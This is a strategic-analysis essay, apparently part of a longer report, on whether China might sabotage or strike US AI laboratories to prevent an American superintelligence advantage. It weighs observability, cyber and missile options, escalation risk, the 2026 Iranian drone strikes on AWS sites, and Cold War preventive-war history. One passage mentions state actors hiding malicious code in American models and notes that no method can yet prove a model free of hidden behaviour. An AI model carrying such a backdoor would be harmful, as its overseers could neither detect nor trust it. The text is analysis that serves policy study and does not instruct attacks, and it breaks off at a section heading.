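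Qian is probably right about the translation, but the phrase is easy to overinterpret. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that the planners gave AGI less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything.

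The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* counters that Beijing is combining AGI and adoption rather than choosing between them. This is a fair point, since factories and hospitals that use AI provide money and data for building better models. An adoption policy is therefore better evidence of how soon Beijing expects superintelligence than of whether it is interested in AGI, because a government that expected superintelligence in 2028 would have little reason to set an adoption target for 2030.

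#### Military writing

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a full-page article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, comes closer to describing a decisive strategic advantage than anything else by Chinese writers in these sources. In it, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University argue that AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons, because it would also speed up science. They suggest that when the two sides' capabilities are unequal, the weaker one might have no chance to act. They also think AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defence, and they end by asking how to guard against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike".

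Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. But he trains commanders and doesn't decide on war, and his article concerns the use of AGI in battle, not attacks on the laboratories building it. The article's translator found no visible follow-up. Later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems and connecting them to command networks. The article shows that the idea was available to Chinese officers by January 2025, but it doesn't show that the leadership accepted it.

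Rong and Hu also warn that armies have so little experience with AGI that they could easily overestimate an adversary's capabilities. If Chinese generals take this warning seriously, they have reason to doubt their own alarm about American AI.

#### Scientists and company heads

Chinese AI companies are much more open about their ambitions. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. But Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Gong Ke, the adviser who suggested rules like those in aviation, think China should concentrate on using AI to solve practical problems. Chan finds in *Does China care about AGI?* that technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. Executives also want to sell shares and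 please officials, so their statements about AGI are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes.

The scientists may have more influence on how Beijing would interpret American progress. Qian finds that many of them expect AGI to need a body. They think a model that understands images and can predict physical events should control a robot, learn from the results, and improve through many such cycles. This is much slower than AI rewriting its own code. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, likewise believes that, besides processing data, AGI would have to sense and influence its surroundings, including people, and adjust to them.

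If the Politburo accepts this theory, it will expect AGI to come from robotics and manufacturing, where China is strong. It might then mistake an American laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion for a company with very good programming tools. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers may favour the theory partly because they are short of computing power, which matters less if the theory is right.

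Chinese laboratories are nevertheless automating their own research. The company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that their system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Although neither called this recursive self-improvement, such work may let Chinese officials learn what self-improving AI can do from their own engineers rather than relying on American companies' claims.

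#### Did anything change in 2026?

Foreign opinion changed more than the official statements did. In September 2025 The Wire China published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. After the release of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026, it ran a piece that called this kind of view a misconception. But good models are evidence of the laboratories' ambition, and they provide little evidence about whether Xi fears an American advantage. In April 2025 ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI. It favoured the sceptic, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The Five-Year Plan and Xi's more urgent tone weaken the sceptic's case a little.

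Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, concluding that people associated with the United States invented and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. He admits that he cannot see into China's defence sector, and Chinese leaders might well keep such fears secret. But secrecy would be odd if Beijing wanted to deter American laboratories, because it would have to let Washington know that it objected. None of the official statements described here contains a deterrent threat.

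The simplest reading is that Chinese leaders consider AI extremely important but do not expect it to decide the balance of power soon. That view could change quickly. IAPS gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to believe it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, mainly because IAPS expects Beijing's awareness to grow as AI improves.

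### What China could see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if each country can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, and doubts that either can. It raises four problems: computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress; progress may come too fast to observe; many separate laboratories share the work; and spying on them may itself cause a crisis.

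China can estimate American computing power from chipmakers' published sales, technology companies' announced spending, and satellite images of data centres and the power stations built to supply them. These sources show roughly how much AI the United States could run, but not what it is running. A company could move half of its chips from serving customers to automated research without building anything or using more electricity. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about an American company.

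For example, suppose Chinese analysts put the chance of an American advantage at 20 per cent and then discover an enormous new data centre. If they think the United States was 95 per cent likely to build it if an advantage was coming and 85 per cent likely to build it otherwise, their estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent. A stolen document showing that AI had taken over nearly all research at an American laboratory would be much better evidence. If they had a 60 per cent chance of finding such a document when an advantage was coming and a 10 per cent chance when it was not, finding it should raise their estimate from 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

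Published models are easy to study, and Chinese researchers follow American work closely. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a large online guide to AGI whose Chinese contributors draw mostly on Western sources, especially Silicon Valley. But American laboratories may keep their best models internal for months, and much of the evidence behind METR's public report on Anthropic is unpublished. American executives also have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors, so Chinese analysts cannot take their announcements at face value.

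Better algorithms are the hardest advance to observe from outside. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and its developers credited their algorithms for part of the saving. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had given no warning. An American laboratory could surprise China in the same way, perhaps with a discovery that a few employees could keep secret.

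Beijing's remaining option is espionage, which could reveal what unreleased models a laboratory has, how it divides its computing power, and how much of the research AI is doing. In 2025, AI Frontiers described security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax" and judged that spying was easier for China than for the United States, since Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. IAPS also expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments.

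Even with complete information about American AI, China could not tell whether the United States had a decisive lead unless it also knew what the AI could do to Chinese nuclear forces. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The most useful signs of danger might therefore appear outside AI laboratories. Beijing would have better reason to worry if American ships kept turning up near Chinese missile submarines that were supposed to be hidden than if an American company doubled its number of chips.

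### Can observation keep up?

Speed is the most serious of the other problems. If a laboratory can make a breakthrough and use it before China clearly understands what is happening, the threat of sabotage won't deter anyone. IAPS replies that an intelligence explosion will probably take months or years, which should give China time to notice, and that a sudden jump would break with the fairly steady progress of the past. It adds that an explosion too slow to surprise China may also be too slow to give the United States a decisive advantage.

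This is a reasonable reply for the early stages. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic took place over about a year, so outsiders could learn about it while it was happening. The reply is less reassuring for the later stages. If AI does speed up research, each further step should take less time, but Chinese officials will still need weeks to check a report and persuade their superiors.

The number of laboratories matters less, because computing power is still very concentrated, as IAPS points out, and a laboratory without much of it is unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some of them at several sites, and others in allied countries. China could still concentrate on a few companies and miss little, unless new methods made huge data centres unnecessary.

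Spying is a more awkward problem because it has several uses. An agent who reports on a laboratory's progress can also steal its models, and software that reads the laboratory's files may be able to damage them. American officials who discovered either would not know whether China was checking for danger, trying to catch up or preparing an attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, though botched missions occasionally brought them close to dangerous escalation.

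Better security would make theft harder but give China less warning. For readers who favour MAIM, IAPS lists the option of keeping cybersecurity below the highest level so that rivals can see what a project is doing. American companies are unlikely to accept this, since the same weaknesses would let in thieves. Formal verification would be a better solution. MAIM's proponents recognise the need to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and they hope AI will eventually help with the checking. AI Frontiers objects that those tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the important thresholds.

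### No obvious line to defend

China could have excellent intelligence and still not know when to act. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a definite event, an AI project can become dangerous through a long series of improvements, none of which would justify a war on its own. IAPS suggests that the United States could exploit this with "salami tactics", adding computing power and enlarging its training runs little by little so that no single step provokes a response. Recursive self-improvement would be hard to use as a red line, because AI already does part of the work of AI research and will probably do more each year. China would have to decide whether to attack when AI did 60 per cent of the work, 90 per cent, or some other share.

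A government could also miss its chance to attack through a series of delays that each seemed sensible. Suppose each month of waiting carries a 2 per cent chance of missing the last moment at which an attack could work. Few leaders would start a war to avoid so small a risk, but if they kept waiting for three years, the chance that they had missed that moment would be about 52 per cent. In the waiting model, leaders who put the chance of an American advantage at 50 per cent should attack at once if they expect the risk of waiting too long to be above 47 per cent.

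A red line might deter even if it is unclear. IAPS compares this to Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably intrude more freely if it knew that none ever would. American leaders might likewise hold back if they thought China would act at some point. China could also clarify its limits gradually, starting with minor cyberattacks that left time to negotiate.

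The comparison is imperfect because NATO members openly claim the right to defend airspace with known boundaries, while China has made no comparable claim about American data centres in any of the statements discussed above. Vague threats can deter, but an American president who has heard no threat has little reason to hold back.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Because no clear line marks when an AI advantage becomes decisive, Chinese leaders might expect a US advantage that is not coming or miss one that is.

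A false alarm could begin with an ordinary commercial decision. An American company might buy a large number of chips, stop publishing its research and tighten security to protect a product from competitors. Chinese analysts could interpret this as a secret attempt to build superintelligence. The Trump administration's new vocabulary makes this mistake more likely, because an American document about "super intelligence" may only concern ordinary chatbots. Intelligence officers who expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one will also tend to pass on doubtful reports.

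Beijing could also miss signs of a real American advance. IAPS notes that doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Those who doubt it could receive an accurate report of an American laboratory's work and dismiss it as another improvement in chatbots. If the American government feared sabotage, it might also release false information to make its projects look less advanced, a tactic that AI Frontiers expects either country to consider.

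If Chinese leaders demand stronger proof before acting, they will usually attack fewer harmless projects but miss more of the dangerous ones. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and secrecy makes that evidence hard to get. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* lists a planned AI-incident channel among the eight outcomes of the September summit, but Beijing would not learn from it what an American laboratory had discovered.

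Fear of an attack can also make one more likely. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. If American leaders thought a false alarm was about to lead China to attack, they might put their forces on alert, and Chinese leaders might take that as proof that the alarm was real.

### Slow, fast and sudden progress

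How much time China would have depends on the speed of the American advance. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials need four months to notice an important change, confirm it and convince the leadership, and that the chance of a serious false alarm in any year is 5 per cent.

| American advance | Time left after the four-month delay | Chance of at least one serious false alarm |
|---|---|---|
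| Ten years | 9 years and 8 months | 40% |
| One year | 8 months | 5% |
| Six weeks | None | Under 1% |

A slow advance gives China time to build better models of its own, strengthen its nuclear forces and negotiate. It also creates many chances for false alarms, though Chinese leaders would usually have time to check them before doing anything drastic. They are more likely to err by getting used to the danger and never finding a moment that seems to justify an attack.

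A sudden jump in AI capability could give the United States its advantage before any warning reached Beijing, leaving China with no decision to make. Chinese leaders who believe such a jump is possible have more reason to attack beforehand, on suspicion alone, because they might get no warning. This risk depends on their taking the possibility seriously, and nothing in their public statements suggests that they do.

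An acceleration lasting about a year is probably the most dangerous. China would have time to see that something was happening and to prepare an attack, but perhaps not to catch up, agree on inspections or find out whether the acceleration would continue. The false-alarm rate would also be higher than in the table, because American laboratories would be announcing frequent startling results, and only some would be true. Chinese leaders who had spent years thinking of AI as an industrial technology would have a few months to decide which results to believe.

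## What sabotage and strikes could achieve, and when they would mean war

If Chinese leaders decided to act against American AI, their choice of method would largely determine r and w in the threshold calculation, where r is the share of the danger that an attack removes and w is the added chance of a major war. The more alarmed leaders put r at 0.8 and w at 0.3. For a missile strike on the United States, 0.8 is probably too high and 0.3 too low.

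### From hacking to nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks the options from mildest to most severe: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and wider hostilities, which might include threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. IAPS has a similar list, but it includes the assassination of leading researchers and goes up to nuclear weapons.

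The table compares four of these options. Its entries are rough judgements, because there is hardly any direct evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open research questions how effective sabotage would be and how likely it would be to escalate.

| Kind of attack | Likely delay to American AI | Could China deny it? | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
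| Cyber sabotage | Days to a few months | Often, at least at first | Low, unless people die or essential services fail |
| Covert physical sabotage | Months at one site, but little nationally | Sometimes, until someone talks | Moderate, and higher if Americans die |
| Conventional missile strikes | Months, or perhaps a year if they destroy many large sites | No | High |
| Nuclear use | Possibly years | No | Nearly certain |

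Cyber sabotage is easy to hide because training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so engineers who get a disappointing model may blame bad luck. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such attacks could do severe damage with little diplomatic fallout. But sabotage that nobody notices can't deter anyone. To frighten the United States into slowing down, China would have to let American officials know it was responsible, and it could then no longer plausibly deny the operation. Admitting responsibility privately might let China warn those officials while still denying the operation in public, provided that nobody leaked the admission.

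China could also try to make the United States distrust its own AI. IAPS suggests that China might hide malicious code in American models, or simply claim to have done so. American commanders would then be reluctant to let a model run their weapons if Beijing might secretly control it, though research would not necessarily slow. Because China could make the claim so easily, American officials would have good reason to doubt it. They would still have to check, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

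Covert physical sabotage is more certain to break something, but it depends on more people, any of whom might get caught and confess. It would probably affect one site at a time. Other American companies would carry on and might hire the sabotaged company's researchers.

Missiles could destroy several sites at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors say nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. But the United States would know within minutes where the missiles came from.

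Nuclear weapons would cause the longest delay. According to IAPS, a few exploding high above the United States could wreck power grids and electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. The explosions might kill few people directly, but a long blackout would kill many, and any American government would treat the explosions as a nuclear attack. The risk of nuclear war would be far above the roughly 7 per cent that even the more alarmed leaders should accept.

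### What would survive

Most of what makes an American AI laboratory valuable is hard to destroy. Its models are files, which it can copy to several places, and hundreds or thousands of people know its methods. Its computing power is the most vulnerable part, but a company could recover to some extent from an attack on it.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for research and 60 to serve its customers. If an attack destroyed all 40 research units, the company could move 40 of the others to research and continue at the same rate. It would lose a great deal of money, but its research would have to slow only if the attack destroyed more than 60 units. If the attack destroyed 80, research would fall by half.

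The example assumes that chips are interchangeable, which is not quite true. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, an article in the French technology press, explains that the largest training runs need their chips close together because thousands of processors constantly exchange results. A company that lost its biggest site might be unable to train its next model on its remaining chips, but it could still run its existing models in smaller data centres. In an intelligence explosion those models would be doing much of the research, so losing the largest sites might slow progress less than their size suggests.

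New chips would also replace lost ones. If American computing power were doubling every year, the chips arriving over the next twelve months would equal everything already installed. If they kept arriving on schedule and there were buildings to house them, the country would regain its old total about seven weeks after losing a tenth of its chips, seven months after losing half, and eleven months after losing nine tenths. It would still have less computing power than if it had lost no chips, but it could continue to compete.

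Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also point out that companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, and that new methods may let them train models across many sites. IAPS answers that computing power is still concentrated enough to be a fairly easy target. This is probably true of a single large training run, but a national effort spread over several companies is a much harder target, because China would have to hit most of them at about the same time.

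### The Iranian strikes of 2026

Until 2026 there was almost no evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. In early March, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026).

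More than seven months after the first strikes, AWS had not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. At the end of April, it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). That same month, AWS lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027 (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

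The attacks may have destroyed few computers. An internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider lists 14 server racks offline and five more affected at the worst-hit site, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. This evidence is second-hand and covers only one building. If the count is accurate, the long delay came mainly from repairing the structure and cooling, drying out the rooms, and arranging safe access with the authorities, rather than from replacing computers. Further attacks interrupted the work, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to ship.

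The strikes disabled several sites for most of a year, but most customers recovered much faster. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. AWS said most customers in the UAE had been able to resume operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach, as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* reports.

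#### Why this is a weak guide to an attack on American AI

Amazon's losses partly exaggerate what China could achieve. AWS was repairing a few sites in a war zone for customers who had mostly left, so it had little reason to hurry. It could also afford the loss. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, puts Amazon's infrastructure spending for the year at $220 billion. A government that thought its national survival depended on AI would repair the most important sites first, whatever the cost. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in one place, and an AI laboratory would be foolish to keep the only copy of its best model in a single building.

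In other respects the comparison makes an AI project look too safe. Engineers design cloud services so that customers such as banks can keep operating when one site fails. But a large training cluster works as a single machine, and there may be no other site big enough to take over its job, so losing it might stop a training run.

The strikes also provide hardly any evidence about w, because Iran was already at war with the United States and hit American property in other countries. A Chinese attack on data centres in the United States would start the fighting.

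### Would a delay help China?

A delay helps China only if China can use it. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and an attack sets them back nine months. If Chinese laboratories carried on undisturbed, they would then be three months ahead.

If China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably not leave the Chinese projects alone. It would now fear a rival's AI, and it could strike Chinese data centres with conventional weapons more easily than China could strike American ones. IAPS expects that this Chinese strategy would probably provoke escalation. It also thinks that Chinese leaders frightened enough to attack would probably be willing to limit their own AI if the United States slowed down too. On this view, the purpose of a delay is to gain time for a bargain. The United States would have to be willing to bargain with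 a country that had just attacked it, and any president would find that hard.

The Gulf provides some evidence about whether attacks discourage construction. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects there has generally continued, despite intermittent fighting and much higher insurance costs. But the strikes seem to have changed the designs. The UAE had planned a single campus near Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power, and six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of the war (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Clubic describes the new version, which is not final, as a network of scattered sites, some underground, with blast-resistant concrete and air defences.

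Protection of this kind also causes delay. Clubic notes that scattering the chips makes large training runs slower and more expensive. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise the total cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would also be very hard to enlarge later. A single Chinese attack could therefore slow American AI both by destroying computers and by frightening the Americans into adopting these protections.

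An attack would work only once, because the United States would then disperse and bury its data centres, leaving China with fewer good targets and a more hostile opponent. It would also weaken the Americans who want to slow AI development for safety reasons. The laboratory heads who supported a slower pace in September 2026 would find that position very hard to defend after an attack, and Congress would probably give the laboratories whatever they asked for.

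### How an attack could become a war

The added chance of a major war, w, is the chance that American officials decide China was responsible, multiplied by the chance that the president then responds with armed force and the chance that the fighting then grows into a major war. If these chances were 50, 20 and 50 per cent for a covert cyberattack, w would be 5 per cent. If they were 100, 90 and 60 per cent for a missile strike on the United States, w would be 54 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a single figure for "an attack" can be misleading because w depends on the kind of attack.

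#### What the United States has said it would do

The American nuclear policy reviews of 2018 and 2022 leave Chinese planners to guess whether an attack on an AI data centre could bring a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as declaring that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review limited this to extreme circumstances, which could include attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept the nuclear option for a narrow range of very destructive non-nuclear attacks.

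In practice the United States has been much more restrained. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon got into critical American infrastructure, and the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) warns that such operations could disrupt the American military in a conflict. The American government removed malicious software and published warnings, but did not use force. But Volt Typhoon was preparing so that it could cause damage later and had not yet caused much, so China can't infer that the United States would tolerate the destruction of a leading AI project.

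An open armed attack would be much more likely to bring a military response. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan within a month of the attacks of September 2001. A president who did nothing after missiles hit a data centre in an American state would probably not survive politically, even if most voters had never heard of the site.

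#### Deaths and blame

The deaths an attack causes may affect the risk of war more than the value of what it destroys. In December 2019 a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, a week after the contractor's death, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases housing American troops. The missiles injured many people but killed none, and President Trump chose not to strike back. This is only one case, and it happened far from the United States, but it suggests that an attacker who wants to avoid war has to avoid killing people.

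Data centres employ few people for their size, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer lives. But many existing data centres are near towns and share their power supply with homes and hospitals, so an attack on their electricity supply could kill people the planners had not considered.

Deniability would also give China only limited protection. A president doesn't need proof that would convince a court, and only a few countries would have both the skill and the motive to sabotage American AI. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make blame harder to assign, because it could imitate another country's coding style and methods. This would help China hide its own operations, but it could also lead the United States to blame China for another country's. Russia, for example, might not mind if China were blamed for a Russian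 attack.

Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high if countries restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage, moderate if private companies continue to develop AI with little government involvement, and low under an international halt to advanced AI development. These ratings are judgements by people who favour the halt. But their concern about sabotage threats is sensible, because the arrangement depends on how visible and vulnerable the AI projects are, and both could change.

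### Missiles that could be nuclear

In December 2025 the Pentagon disclosed that China had put into service the DF-27, its first publicly known conventional ballistic missile able to hit the continental United States. According to Erickson (2025), in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, the missile has an estimated range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, and China is the first country publicly known to have an operational intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. The DF-27 can reach Hawaii, Alaska and part of the continental United States, which The Tribune identifies as the northwest.

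This seriously threatens some data centres, but it could not destroy American AI. The northwest has many data centres, but Virginia and Texas, which have some of the largest concentrations, are out of range. China could try to bring shorter-range missiles closer by submarine, but it might lose the submarine. It would also need to keep many of its DF-27s for American ships and bases in the Pacific, since one version is an anti-ship missile. China's conventional forces could damage part of the American effort, but doing so would give the United States a strong reason to fight, which is close to the worst combination of r and w.

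The missiles might also look like a nuclear attack. Satellites can detect a launch and radar can predict roughly where a missile will land, but neither can show what kind of warhead it carries. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that the DF-27 might have a nuclear version as well as conventional ones. Erickson warns that China's use of the same missile families for nuclear and conventional warheads could cause misinterpretation in a crisis. One of the two American bases for nuclear missile submarines is in Washington state, within the DF-27's range, so a missile aimed at a data centre could look for some minutes like one aimed at the base.

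An American president would not have to respond during those minutes, because most of the submarines would be safe at sea and a handful of missiles could not disarm the United States. I expect most presidents would wait to see what exploded, but nobody has ever had to make this decision.

Chinese commanders could also misread an American attack. If the United States fired back at the launchers, it might destroy nuclear missiles it had mistaken for conventional ones, and the commanders might conclude that the Americans were trying to disarm them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon thinks China is concentrating on lower-yield nuclear weapons and on the ability to counterstrike early. A force that can respond early is harder to destroy on the ground, but its commanders have less time to check whether they are mistaken. Erickson adds that China has so far been unwilling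 to hold sustained talks on reducing the risks from either kind of missile.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would probably begin for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Pentagon says China expects to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027, and lists invasion, bombardment and possibly a blockade among China's options. That doesn't mean China plans to start a war, but a war over Taiwan would change its calculation about whether to sabotage or strike American AI.

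Once the two countries were at war, China would already have suffered most of the losses that might have deterred it from attacking AI infrastructure in the United States. Sanctions would be in place, trade would have collapsed, and an attack could no longer start a war. IAPS expects such attacks to seem "less outlandish" in these circumstances.

The remaining danger is that the war becomes nuclear. Suppose that China's other losses from attacking American data centres fall to 1, but that the attack adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a nuclear war, in which China would lose 1,000. The expected loss is then 6, and the more alarmed leaders' threshold drops from 0.32 to about 0.08. If the attack adds a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the expected loss is 21 and the threshold is about 0.29, almost as high as in the peacetime example, which left out nuclear war. A war over Taiwan therefore makes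 an attack on American AI much more attractive only if Chinese leaders think they can keep that attack from going nuclear. They might also want to leave the American mainland alone because many American voters may care little about Taiwan, and bombing Texas or Oregon would give them a reason to care.

#### The chip plants

China could do more lasting damage to American AI by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made there, chiefly by the manufacturer TSMC. If China destroyed the chip plants or blockaded the island, American laboratories would keep the chips they had but get few new ones.

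Cutting off the supply of new chips would have a slow effect at first. If American computing power would otherwise double every year and the cutoff were complete, after one year the country would have half the computing power it would have had otherwise, and after two years a quarter. After about seven months, it would have less than if China had destroyed half of the existing American chips and left the supply alone. The cutoff would not be complete, because TSMC also has a plant in Arizona and American companies would have some chips in storage.

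Seven months could be too long, because an intelligence explosion that had already begun might run its course on the chips in place. The loss of Taiwan's plants would also hurt Chinese manufacturers, who buy many chips from the island, and it would not give China the lead quickly. If China started with a tenth of American computing power and doubled its own every year while the United States stood still, it would need more than three years to catch up. Attacking the plants is therefore a reasonable way to slow a gradual American advance, but it would probably not stop a sudden one.

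Fear of American AI could also affect when a Taiwan war began. Chinese leaders who expected AI to make Taiwan impossible to conquer by 2030 would have a reason to invade in 2028. This would be a preventive war, even if China fired no missiles at American data centres.

### What a war would cost the Party

The Chinese government says it will not compromise on its "core interests", which the Pentagon lists as the Communist Party's control of the country, economic development, and China's sovereignty and territorial claims. A decisive American advantage might threaten all three at some uncertain date, but a major war with the United States would damage economic development almost at once. China exports goods worth nearly a fifth of its annual output and imports most of its oil, much of it by sea, where the American navy is strong.

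War's effect on the Party's control is harder to predict. It might rally the public at first, but defeat, mass unemployment or the deaths of many soldiers could turn people against the leadership. The Pentagon describes the Party as highly sensitive to criticism that it is failing to defend Chinese interests. This could make its leaders reluctant both to start a war they might lose and to back down from one once the public was watching. A secret operation is easier to abandon because the public doesn't know about it.

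All of this favours options short of open attack. The more alarmed leaders count a certain American advantage as a loss of 90 and a major war as a loss of 60. Suppose covert sabotage would remove 20 per cent of the danger, but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a major war and do other harm of 1. Its expected harm is then 4, and sabotage is better than doing nothing if the chance of an American advantage is above 0.22. A missile strike might remove 40 per cent of the danger, which would save at most 36. But if it added 54 percentage points to the chance of war and did other harm of 5, its expected harm would be about 37, so these leaders should not launch it even if they are certain that the advantage is coming. If they count a major war as a loss of 90 because defeat might bring down the Party, the threshold for sabotage rises only to about 0.31.

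Options that involve no attack, such as theft and bargaining, are even safer. China is also enlarging its nuclear forces, which the Pentagon expects to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. About 50 of those would survive a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them. Chinese leaders can do all of this without knowing when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive, and most of it would be useful to them even if it never did.

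Holding back American AI for years would take repeated sabotage, because each operation might gain only a few weeks. If each one carried an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a major war, ten would together carry a 40 per cent chance, not far below the 54 per cent for a missile strike. American investigators would also learn from each attempt, so later operations would probably be less effective and easier to trace.

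## How states have treated a rival's coming weapon

Governments have often considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but have usually decided against it. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had already begun. No state is known to have openly bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed country in peacetime. This suggests that China would be unlikely to attack American AI, though China has twice fought a nuclear-armed power when its leaders thought their position was getting worse.

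### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others saw a case for confronting the Soviet Union, by war if necessary, before it had the bomb too. As *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes it, they reasoned that the democracies should have fought a preventive war against Hitler, and that Stalin's Soviet Union deserved one. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war also became widespread among Americans who feared an atomic attack, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

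The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's 1950 review of American strategy, predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 bombs by 1954. It still rejected a surprise attack, arguing that many Americans would find one repugnant and that it probably would not work. American bombers could do enormous damage, but the Soviet army could probably still overrun most of Europe. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

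Some American leaders were still tempted by preventive war. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

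The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in his article *A "Wasting Asset"* that the idea of preventive war had much more influence in these years than most scholars had realised. In a later book he says the evidence changed his mind. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, admire the book, though two of them think he overstates the importance of preventive war. Even if Trachtenberg is right, American leaders did not start such a war, although they were nearly certain that the danger was coming and had a large lead in the weapons they would have used. Chinese leaders would have neither that certainty nor such a lead.

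### The United States and the Chinese bomb

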